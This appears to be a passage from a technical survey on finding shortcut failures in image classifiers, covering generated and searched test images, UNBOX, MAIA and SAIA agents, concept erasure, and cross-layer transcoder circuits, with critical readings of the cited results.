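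A caption that raises the failure rate may not describe the main cause. A person thought of testing snow because the model's wrong label was "snow leopard". When the team generated images of Persian cats walking in snow, the overall failure rate was 8.15%, about 13 times the rate for the green background that the program had found.

To check that the failures weren't specific to one image generator, the team also tested images from DALL·E 2 and Google Image Search, using 30 per prompt or query. With DALL·E 2, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from zero to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower. In the Google results, it rose from zero to two, and the number of crayfish labelled as fences rose from zero to four. The DALL·E 2 result for flies is convincing, but two extra errors among 30 real photographs could easily be chance.

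### Searching for real images instead

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that searches for real test images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", CLIP finds matching images, and the user marks a few of the tested model's answers as right or wrong. AdaVision then combines the topic's text embedding with the embeddings of up to three images, preferring ones the model got wrong, and searches again, so each round moves towards images that are difficult for the model. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics.

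Forty people with graduate-level training tested strong models for 15 to 20 minutes with AdaVision and for the same time with a plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve of them found at least two distinct bugs with AdaVision, and one did with the plain search. Some found that an image classifier associated kitchen worktops with microwaves, and others found that an object detector missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

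Gao and colleagues also tested the descriptions on new images. They took 30 topics from AdaVision and 30 from each of two versions of Domino, searched for new images of each topic, and counted the failures among the first 50 that fit the description.

| Source of the description | Failure rate, large vision transformer | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, phrases from a template | 8.6% | 20.4% |
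| Domino, phrases from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures overstate Domino's performance because they exclude the 62% and 33% of its descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the class. One of its sensible descriptions, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", fitted the original errors, but the transformer failed on only 10% of new images that matched it. People helped AdaVision and could drop an idea when new images did not support it.

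The team then trained the transformer further on 600 images from the AdaVision topics. Its accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training instead on 600 ordinary images of the same classes raised it to 82.5%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the diagnosis. Accuracy did not fall on related topics that the training might have harmed, such as kitchens that do contain a microwave.

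AdaVision uses real images, which avoids the faults of a generator, but the original difficulty returns because a banana on a kitchen worktop differs from other bananas in lighting, distance and much else. Gao and colleagues note that an image generator could replace the collection of real images.

### UNBOX: searching with only the output probabilities

Companies sell some classifiers as online services that return probabilities and nothing else. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, present a method for this case. It searches for words whose picture gets a high probability for a chosen class, and it doesn't need the weights, the training images or even the name of the class. Each step works like this:

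1. A text-to-image model draws the current prompt. The search starts from "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns sₜ, the probability of the chosen class at step t.
3. The program turns the recent scores into a short instruction in words.
4. A language model, the feedback agent, reads the prompt and the instruction and suggests changes.
5. A second agent, the updater, rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

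Step 3 replaces the gradient, which the service doesn't reveal. It uses a running average of earlier scores and two other quantities:

s̄ₜ₋₁ = α sₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) s̄ₜ₋₂

trend: Tₜ = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁

intensity: Iₜ = max(0, τ − sₜ)

Here α sets how much the latest score counts in the average, and τ is the target score, 0.01 in the ImageNet tests. An even spread over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001. The trend is "up" above 0.0001, "down" below −0.0001 and "flat" in between. The intensity measures how far the score is below the target, and the program sorts it into "strong", "moderate" or "micro" changes. The trend gives the direction of the search and the intensity the size of the next step.

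In an invented example, the hidden class is "dog sled" and α is 0.5. The previous score was 0.002 and the average before it was 0.001, so the running average is 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0015. The current prompt, "a husky standing in snow", scores 0.004. This gives

T = 0.004 − 0.0015 = 0.0025

I = 0.01 − 0.004 = 0.006

The trend is "up". Suppose the intensity counts as "moderate". The program looks up the matching phrases and passes them to the feedback agent. They mean that confidence has improved and the prompt is on the right track, but that it needs larger adjustments. The agent suggests giving the dog something to pull, and the updater writes "a husky pulling a wooden sled through snow". If this scores 0.3, the program stores it because the score is above 0.01. It then draws "husky", "sled" and "snow" separately and scores each picture.

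The five best words become the description of the class. The feedback agent also receives the best prompts so far and the last ten attempts, which helps the search avoid repeating itself. The search stops when the classifier predicts the class for ten images in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes 15 seconds on two powerful graphics processors, so a search can take up to about four hours per class.

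### What UNBOX found

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They compared the five words for each class with the class name, with keywords from captions of training images, and with validation images. CLIP-Dissect and WWW name neurons using the weights and a set of images, while DEXTER uses only the weights. Each cell gives the ResNet-50's score first, then the transformer's.

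| Method | Class name | Training captions | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

The paper calls these scores similarities, but random words score 0.03, or about one in 30, so the scores are probably the share of cases in which the words fit the right class better than the other 29. If so, UNBOX's words identified about 19 of the 30 ResNet-50 classes by name. That is impressive for a method with so little access, although CLIP-Dissect did better on the ResNet-50 and WWW matched the validation images better for both networks.

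Matching the class name is an odd goal for debugging, since a method that exposes a shortcut should produce words that don't match. For "snorkel", UNBOX found that the ResNet-50 responded to water, waves and sea animals. For "space bar", the transformer responded to scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that such findings lower the scores, so a low score can indicate either a biased classifier or a failed search. They give "howler monkey" as an example of a failed search, because the classifier seems to use textures in the foliage that are hard to put into words.

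For Waterbirds and CelebA, the search starts from "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity", and τ is 0.9. When an image scores highly, a vision-language model lists five details in it, and the program counts them. Frequent details included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. To test these words, the team used CLIP to group the training images by them, then retrained the classifier with group DRO. The table shows the worst-group accuracy.

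| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| Groups from UNBOX's words | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Groups from Bias-to-Text's keywords | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The words were good enough to find the right groups. But this repair needs the training images, so a customer of an online service couldn't make it. It is also a crude measure of the diagnosis, because almost any method that comes up with "water" will do well.

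Carnemolla and colleagues claim that people find the descriptions accurate and meaningful, and they list human validation among their contributions, but their account of the experiments includes no results from that validation.

### Agents that plan their own experiments

UNBOX repeats one kind of experiment, while MAIA, a system described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), chooses among several. In MAIA, a vision-language model writes short programs that call tools to generate images, edit them, find the real images that a neuron or classifier responds to most, and summarise results. The model then uses the results to plan the next experiment. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses such an agent to name visual concepts and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

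Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a check on the agent's conclusion in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their version, SAIA, first forms hypotheses about what a classifier relies on and tests them with tools like MAIA's. A separate language model then writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. The classifier scores the resulting images. If the two sets' scores are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

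In one case, SAIA concluded that a classifier relied on educational settings to recognise teddy bears. In the check, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

The team tested SAIA on 130 models with known dependencies. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a condition, such as a beach behind a bird. If the condition is missing, the system lowers the detector's score. These models are simpler than a trained network, where a dependency may be weak, partial or mixed with others.

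SAIA's descriptions predicted high and low scores better with each round, and better than those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools. That test closely resembles the check SAIA uses to improve its answers, which gives SAIA an advantage. For the stronger dependencies, a language model that compared the descriptions with the known dependency chose SAIA's in only 59% to 62% of pairings, where 50% would mean no difference.

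Ten further models had two dependencies each. The table shows how many of them each agent worked out completely.

| Rule in the model | SAIA | MAIA-style agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Needs either one | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The basic strategy of changing one thing at a time fails on the "either" rule. If the agent turns a wooden bench on a beach into a metal one, the beach keeps the score high, and the wood seems irrelevant. If it replaces only the beach, the wood keeps the score high, so the agent has to remove both to reveal the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one dependency, but it found neither in three of the five models. For the bench, it concluded that the score depended on traditional park benches, which are often wooden, in natural settings.

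SAIA also examined CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector, and reported that CLIP uses classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8 relies on crossings to detect pedestrians. Relying on crossings could be dangerous in a self-driving car, since people also step into the road elsewhere. It is harder to call CLIP's use of classrooms a fault, because little else in a photograph shows that somebody is a teacher.

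### When an edit changes more than the suspected cause

All these tests assume that the images differ mainly in the suspected feature. The prompts "a duck on a lake" and "a duck on grass" produce two different ducks, perhaps in different poses and at different distances. If the model assigns "waterbird" a lower probability for the second image, this may be because the grass hides the duck's feet.

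Editing a picture keeps more of it fixed than generating a new one. *DiG-IN* (2023) describes a method that edits a real photograph to make a chosen neuron more or less active. Raising the activity of a suspicious neuron for "fiddler crab" adds sand, and lowering it removes the sand. But replacing a lake with grass may also alter the light or the outline of the bird. An engineer can check for this by replacing the lake with another lake. If that shifts the score as much as the grass did, the original result is little evidence that the model relies on water.

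Generators also draw the wrong thing. Wiles and colleagues found the wrong object in 1.45% of images from unambiguous prompts, which is not small compared with the failure rates they report. One prompt, for a lemon slice on a salt shaker, produced a lemon with no visible salt shaker. Newer generators still have trouble with detailed prompts. In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026), 19.6% of 2,000 prompts produced no acceptable image in four attempts, and these failures were concentrated among prompts involving position, colour and counting. A person, or a model other than the one under test, therefore needs to check that each image matches its prompt.

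### When the generator's habit looks like the classifier's

Checking that an image shows the right object doesn't catch details that the generator adds by itself. Suppose it adds water behind 90% of ducks and 10% of sparrows, and the classifier uses only the bill. The classifier's high-scoring images will be ducks, so about 90% of them will show water. An engineer who lists the common details in those images will wrongly report that the classifier relies on water.

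UNBOX's test on Waterbirds is open to this objection because it counts the details in high-scoring pictures of birds. "Water" is the right answer for that classifier, but the count might also have produced "water" for a classifier without the fault. Running UNBOX on a second classifier, trained with balanced backgrounds, would show whether it can distinguish the two classifiers, but Carnemolla and colleagues do not report such a run. The test of single words is better evidence, since a picture of water with no bird in it should not score as a waterbird.

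Such biases are common. Wiles and colleagues found that 9% of generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 real ones. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. They then tested SAIA on a tie detector that relies on the presence of a man, varying how often the generator drew men from never to always. SAIA found the dependency every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator was biased towards men. This is encouraging, though it covers only one detector. In another test, they sent empty prompts in half of the calls to the generator, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of trials.

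The most direct control is to specify the suspected feature in every prompt, so that the generator can't choose it. For the bird classifier, that means generating all four combinations in the table of ducks and sparrows and comparing backgrounds for each bird:

effect of water = average of (score on water − score on grass)

For the classifier that uses the bill, the differences are 0.9 − 0.9 and 0.1 − 0.1, so the effect is 0. For the classifier that uses the background, both differences are 0.8. The generator's tendency to put ducks on water no longer affects the result, provided it follows the prompts.

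An image generator's tendency to favor certain layouts needs a different control. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual system, used generated images to test descriptions of what each neuron responds to. A generator may not draw an edge at the angle a neuron prefers, so the researchers rotated and transformed every image before testing it. An engineer could do the same for a classifier that seems to depend on an object's position.

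A second generator helps rule out the quirks of the first, but both may have learned from web pictures in which ducks are usually on water. Real photographs provide a more independent check. Li and colleagues collected photographs with and without the features that SAIA had identified in CLIP and YOLOv8, and compared the average scores.

| Model and object | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
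|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences have the same direction in real photographs, which supports SAIA's findings, but their sizes don't agree well. The effect for wine glasses nearly disappears, while the effect for cyclists is five times as large. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the real photographs can also differ in other ways. An engineer with access to the weights can also change the concept inside the network instead of changing the picture.

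## Which concepts cause the wrong prediction?

An engineer can test whether a suspected concept causes the wrong prediction by removing it from the network's embedding of the photograph and checking whether the predicted label changes. Researchers call this concept erasure.

### Erasing one concept

The simplest version subtracts the part of the embedding z that lies along the concept vector c, which has a length of 1:

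r = z − (z · c)c

The result r is at right angles to c, so the concept's strength in r is zero. If the head labels z "waterbird" and r "landbird", the "waterbird" label depended on something in the direction of c.

Removing one concept from an embedding may also weaken others, because concept vectors overlap. Suppose "water" is (1, 0), "boat" is (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding of a ship is (2, 1). The embedding's dot product with each concept is 2. Subtracting its component along "water" leaves (0, 1), whose dot product with "boat" is 0.8. If the label changes, the weaker "boat" could be the reason.

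Canizales and colleagues compare three ways of erasing a concept. Their own, orthogonal erasure, makes the smallest change that sets the erased concepts to zero and leaves the dot products of all the others as they were:

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

C contains the concept vectors as columns, and t lists the desired dot products. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of CᵀC, which works even when some vectors are redundant. In the example, the result is (0, 2.5), which keeps "boat" at 2 but moves the embedding further.

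The second method, SpLiCE, rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, leaving out the concept to be erased. The rebuilt embedding can get a different label from the original even before any concept is erased. This happened so often with VGG19, an older network design, that the team stopped using SpLiCE with that network.

The third comes from *LEACE* (2023) and uses examples labelled for the concept. It finds the smallest change to the embeddings that removes all correlation with those labels, which guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that nonlinear classifiers can still recover a concept after linear erasure. A linear head can't use what remains, but if the engineer erases the concept in an early layer, the nonlinear layers after it could.

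Erasing a concept can also remove information the task needs. Earlier work suggests that linear methods do this, according to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). The problem would be hard to avoid on the Waterbirds dataset, where most training images with water also show a waterbird. Removing everything that correlates with water would remove part of what distinguishes the birds.

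### When either of two concepts is enough

Erasing one concept at a time can mislead in the same way as blurring one part of a photograph at a time. Suppose a classifier predicts "ship" if an embedding contains "harbour", or if it contains both "metallic" and "long", and a photograph's embedding contains all three. Erasing any one of them would leave the prediction unchanged, so none would appear to cause it.

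| Erased | Remaining | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Metallic, long | Ship |
| Metallic | Harbour, long | Ship |
| Long | Harbour, metallic | Ship |
| Metallic, long | Harbour | Ship |
| Harbour, metallic | Long | Not ship |
| Harbour, long | Metallic | Not ship |
| All three | None | Not ship |

No single erasure changes the label, so Canizales and colleagues look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that keeps the label when every other concept is erased. The two here are {harbour} and {metallic, long}. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label when every other concept is kept. The two here are {harbour, metallic} and {harbour, long}. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it would do, so the set of all three concepts is not a contrastive explanation.

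Each contrastive set contains at least one concept from every abductive set, because otherwise an abductive set would be left unchanged and would still produce the label. One of the team's search methods uses this relationship to find both kinds of set together.

The abductive sets show which shortcuts can produce a prediction on their own. If {harbour} is enough for "ship", the engineer should test photographs of lorries in a harbour. The contrastive sets show which concepts would have to be removed to change the classifier's answer.

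### The assumption that makes the search affordable

Strictly, a set of concepts is abductive only if retaining it keeps the label the same no matter which other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts, checking a set of ten would take 2²⁹⁰ tests.

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. They then need to test only the case where everything outside the set is erased, which takes one pass through the head. If the label stays the same in that case, it stays the same in all the others, because they only restore concepts.

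Real classifiers can easily break this rule, since restoring "wheels" might change a prediction from ship to truck. To see how often this happens, the team took common abductive sets and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The predicted label stayed the same in 88% of checks for deer that CLIP classified correctly, 75% for cats with VGG19 and 72% for cars with ResNet18. For satellite images of rivers that ResNet18 mistook for crops, it stayed the same in only 53%. The team concludes that the rule holds in "the great majority" of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% for rivers.

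Their results for ResNet18 and cars also contain a direct violation. With orthogonal erasure, retaining "taxi" alone keeps the label "car" for 86% of the images, and erasing a set of six other concepts changes it for 19%. These shares add up to 105%, so for at least 5% of the images, "taxi" is enough to keep the label by itself but not when nearly 300 other concepts are retained too.

The assumption matters less for contrastive sets, and Canizales and colleagues prove that their definition doesn't need it. But two of the three search methods shrink a large set by removing one concept at a time, so they can miss a smaller set if the assumption fails. Suppose erasing {a} changes the label, erasing any two of a, b and c doesn't, and erasing all three does. A search that starts from {a, b, c} would stop there and miss {a}, because removing any one concept leaves a pair whose erasure doesn't change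 the label.

### Results for CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19

The team tested CLIP as a zero-shot classifier with 150 concepts, ResNet18 with 300 and VGG19 with 200. The images came from RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, which has satellite photographs in ten classes. For ResNet18 and VGG19, they used a linear map to move each embedding into CLIP's space, erased concepts there using vectors made from captions, and used a second linear map to return the result to the original space.

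A single photograph can have hundreds of explanations. One search found an average of 548 abductive sets per car image for ResNet18. Canizales and colleagues therefore count how often each set occurs across a group of images. In each of the four groups they highlight, five or fewer sets were enough to cover every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more images than larger sets did. The table shows the most widely shared sets for some correctly classified images. The abductive sets come from orthogonal erasure, and the contrastive sets from whichever method gave the highest share.

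| Model and class | Abductive set (share of images) | Contrastive set (share of images) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frog | Reptile (94%) | Reptile (99%) |
| CLIP, deer | Hunting (74%) | Hunting (58%) |
| ResNet18, car | Negative flight (88%) | Wheel, negative barrier (89%) |
| VGG19, cat | Milk (57%) | Negative agricultural (35%) |

Erasing a negative concept raises its strength to zero, so erasing "flight" from a car makes the embedding slightly more like something that flies.

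Some of these concepts are reasonable, while "milk" for cats looks like a spurious correlation. Others are harder to interpret, such as the set boat, sausage, wreck and sea, which was one of CLIP's five most widely shared sets for ships. The team asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant. Most explanations contained relevant concepts, but many mixed them with irrelevant ones. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, though the team suggests the linear map may be the cause.

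The choice of erasure method also affects the diagnosis. For ResNet18 and cars, erasing "Civic" with LEACE changes the label of 88% of the images. With orthogonal erasure, the most common contrastive set has six concepts and applies to only 19%. The network is the same in both cases, so the size of a set depends on the erasure method as well as the network.

A "sufficient" set of concepts such as {taxi} may produce the label only in combination with information that the vocabulary doesn't cover. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and 300 concept vectors span at most 300 of them, so orthogonal erasure leaves at least 212 untouched. These remaining dimensions may contribute to the label, though they aren't enough to produce it by themselves, because the team excluded images that kept their label when every listed concept was erased.

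Canizales and colleagues also explain some sets by words with two meanings. One of ResNet18's sets for deer combines "racks" with negative "industrial", and they suggest that the network separates antlers from storage racks. But ResNet18 never learned the word "rack". The ambiguity is in CLIP's text vector, and negative "industrial" may just correct for it.

### Can erasure repair misclassified images?

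The same search works on errors. If ResNet18 mislabels a truck, a contrastive set lists concepts whose removal eliminates the wrong label, and the team presents such sets as possible repairs. With LEACE, erasing "Civic" changed the label for 75% of the misclassified trucks, "taxi" for 70% and "van" for 65%. When CLIP mistook horses for cars, erasing "taxi" or "driver" changed the label for every image. When VGG19 mistook deer for cars, erasing "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" did the same. The reported percentages suggest that these two groups contained only nine horses and five deer.

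A contrastive set only has to change the label, so a truck mistaken for a car might be relabeled as a ship. The concepts may also reveal little about the cause of the error. "Taxi" is nearly a synonym for "car", so removing it will lower the "car" score whatever caused the error. A concept such as "parking" is more useful because it suggests that the background was the cause.

An engineer also can't apply the edit to every image, because erasing "Civic" changes the label for 75% of the misclassified trucks but for 88% of the correctly classified cars too. The sets are better used as hypotheses about which photographs to collect.

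To compare erasure with image editing, the team used an image generator to remove the same concepts from photographs, such as the sea and the freight around a ship. The network still predicted the original class for 96% of the edited images. The removed concepts remained positive in the embeddings, and the team concludes that encoders infer concepts from context. For example, a ship's hull may be enough to activate "sea".

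Another possible reason is that the vector for "sea" overlaps with features of ships, so erasing it also damages the evidence for the ship. Either way, a concept that is necessary in the embedding may have little to do with the matching pixels, so an engineer who removed the sea from the training photographs might not fix anything.

### Features learned from the network itself

All these explanations depend on a list of words. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn features from the network's own activations, and people name those features afterwards.

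They address the problem of neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as lakes and car windscreens. As Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, explain, a network can encode more features than it has dimensions, so different concepts share the same activations. An SAE spreads them out again over a much longer list:

z = φ(Ex)

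x̂ = Dz

Here x is a layer's activation vector, E and D are learned matrices, and φ sets most of the features in z to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Ideally, lakes and windscreens get separate features.

An SAE describes one layer, so it doesn't show how "yellow" in an early layer contributes to "school bus" in a later one. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) address this. *CLT-Forge* (2026) credits them to the AI company Anthropic, which developed them for language models. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) adapts them to vision transformers.

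Each layer of a vision transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between patches of the image, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each patch separately. A CLT imitates the MLPs. It turns the input xˡ of the MLP in layer l into sparse features, and predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k≤l} W_dec^{k→l} zᵏ

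Chen and colleagues used 6,144 features per layer, with a sparsity setting of 35. Using more features, or allowing more to be active at once, improved the reconstruction but made individual features harder to interpret.

CLTs imitate the MLPs well but not exactly. Chatzoudis and colleagues' own CLTs for CLIP reproduced between 85% and 95% of the variation in MLP outputs, averaged over the layers. In one network, the best version reproduced at least 96% in the first and last layers but about 86% in some of the middle ones. A fault in the variation that a CLT doesn't reproduce wouldn't show up in its features.

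### Reading connections from the weights

In a CLT, every feature has a decoder vector for each later layer it writes to, and an encoder vector that determines what activates it. To measure the connection from feature s to a later feature t, Chen and colleagues add up what s writes to the layers in between and compare the total with what t reads:

w(s→t) = (Σₗ W_decˢˡ) · W_encᵗ

In an invented example, "yellow" writes (1, 2) to one layer and (0, 1) to the next, for a total of (1, 3). If the encoder vector of "school bus" is (2, 1), the weight between the two concepts is 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The calculation uses no images, so the weight is the same for every photograph.

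Two features can have a large weight by accident even if they almost never occur together. The team therefore multiplies the weight by how often both are active:

ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t both active) × w(s→t)

If "yellow" and "school bus" are both active 10% of the time, their connection has a value of 0.5. A feature with a weight of 8 that is active with "school bus" only 1% of the time gets 0.08. The features and their reweighted connections form what the team calls a global concept circuit. (The weights no longer describe the network alone, because the second factor depends on the images used to measure it.)

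To test these connections, the team found the ten earlier features most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes. They replaced each feature's activation with its average value and measured the classifier's accuracy. DINO is a network trained on images without labels, and the supervised network is an ordinary transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised |
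|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by reweighted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

CLIP's accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.22 with the reweighted connections, while replacing random features raises it slightly to 0.66. Random features are a weak comparison because many may be inactive on the class. Co-activation is a better comparison, and the reweighted connections clearly beat it for CLIP and the supervised network. The advantage is smaller for DINO, at 0.62 against 0.67 for raw weights.

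### Circuits for a single image

The team also extracts an instance concept circuit, which contains the features that influenced one prediction. The strength of the connection from s to t is now the activation of s multiplied by the gradient of t with respect to s, summed over all patches. After the team removes the weak connections, a circuit for a school bus runs from colours and textures, through wheels and windows, to the bus itself.

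Two scores measure how much of the network's behaviour such a circuit C accounts for:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

completeness = the same formula with G \ C in place of C

m is a measure such as the class score, G is the full set of features, and ∅ means that every feature is replaced with its average. G \ C is everything outside the circuit. Suppose the class score is 10 with all the features, 2 with none, 8 with only the circuit, and 3 with everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75, and completeness is (3 − 2)/(10 − 2) ≈ 0.13. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it means little of the behaviour remains without the circuit.

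On CLIP, circuits from CLTs beat circuits from SAEs by an average of 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness. CLTs were also better on the other two networks. The scores measure how a group of features behaves, so they don't show that the features' names are correct.

### Flagging spurious links automatically

Chen and colleagues use the global circuit to search for shortcuts without a predefined list of candidates. For each class, they find a late feature that strongly influences the class score, then check how often earlier features are active with it on images of the class from three datasets. They label an earlier feature spurious if it is strongly connected to the late feature but rarely active with it, causal if it is strongly connected and often active with it, and non-discriminative if it is often active but weakly connected.

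The method flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, which agrees with earlier research. These are plausible shortcuts, but they cover only two classes, and the team didn't measure how many of the flagged features were false alarms.

The rule would also misjudge shortcuts, the most familiar fault in this field. If nearly every waterbird in a dataset is on water, the water feature has a strong connection and frequent co-activation, so the rule would count it as causal. Combining datasets helps only if the shortcut is rarer in the combined images. The rule could also flag a real but seldom visible feature, such as a hummingbird's spread tail, as spurious.

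The connections in the formula already include co-activation, so a feature that is rarely active with the class needs a very large raw weight to stand out. But the reweighting was meant to suppress large raw weights between features that rarely occur together.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues then tried to correct a bird classifier without retraining it. They trained a linear head on CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds and extracted one circuit from training images with water and another from images with land. Features in both circuits should describe the birds, so they kept those. Features in only one circuit should describe the background, and they replaced these with their average values.

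| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random features replaced | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Standard SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| CLT circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.0% over SpLiCE is in percentage points, from 0.60 to 0.71. The gain over the original classifier is 23 points. SpLiCE requires somebody to choose concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest", whereas this method selects the features automatically. But it still requires knowing which training images have water and which have land, so somebody must already suspect that the background is causing the errors.

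The table leaves out both groups of birds on water, so the result is hard to judge. A classifier that simply predicted "waterbird" more often would also do better on waterbirds on land and slightly worse on landbirds on land. The random replacement shows how easily predictions can shift, in that case towards "landbird". Accuracy for landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, since it should rise if the classifier relies less on the background and fall if it only predicts "waterbird" more often.

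The method of choosing features could also remove relevant ones. If a feature for webbed feet appeared only in the water circuit, the method would remove it as background.

### Imperfect erasure and unfamiliar embeddings

Erasing a concept in CLIP's space may not remove it from the original network. Canizales and colleagues checked this with concept detectors trained on labelled images in the original space, where a reading near 1 means the concept is present and near 0 means it is absent. For one set of images, the ResNet18 reading for "horns" was 0.77 at first and 0.65 after mapping to CLIP's space and back. Erasing "horns" in CLIP's space before mapping back reduced it only to 0.42. For VGG19, the mapping alone reduced the reading from 0.99 to 0.44, so a changed label could come from the mapping rather than the erasure. Sending the embedding through both maps without erasing anything would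 control for this.

The edited embedding may also be unlike that of any real image, because retaining one concept and erasing 299 others is an extreme change. The head will still assign it a label. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's activations outside their natural range. The shift can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that give the expected result for the wrong reason.

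Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether such cases can be detected. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. The obvious warning sign, the distance between the edited activations and the nearest natural ones, worked badly. On a pronoun task, its AUC for finding successes that relied on a planted pathway was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing.

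A better test restricted the later units to values they take in normal use and checked how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway produced unusual values in individual units. When every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

It isn't clear how common this problem is in practice. In unmodified language models from two families, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity, but in one test of a third family, about 30% did. Vision networks may differ. The risk is lower for Canizales and colleagues, who edit the embedding just before a linear head, because there are no later units to activate. The circuit experiments change features throughout the network, so they could activate hidden pathways.

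Chen and colleagues acknowledge that CLTs reflect attention only indirectly. Attention carries information from the background patches to the part of the network that makes the prediction, so a circuit may omit part of how water affects the label.

Finally, a person still has to name the features. Chen and colleagues do this by looking at the images that activate a feature most and at the patches where it is active. If those images show painted freight cars, "graffiti" is a natural name, but the feature might respond to bright lettering or to any strong colour on metal. The ablation results would be the same under all three names, but an engineer would need to collect different photographs for each. Testing the feature on graffiti on a brick wall and on a freight car with a printed logo would help to choose between the names.

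## Do explanations help people find faults?

A saliency map, a concept score or a group of failing images helps engineers only if they interpret it correctly. Three research teams have tested whether people do, by asking participants to rate classifiers, describe failing images, or pick a planted fault from a list. Explanations helped in all three settings, but people still missed or misdescribed many faults.

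### A tag, stripes and a blurred background

The faults in the 2020 study's dog classifiers included an obvious one, reliance on the background. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied signals that a user has no reason to expect. Its example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

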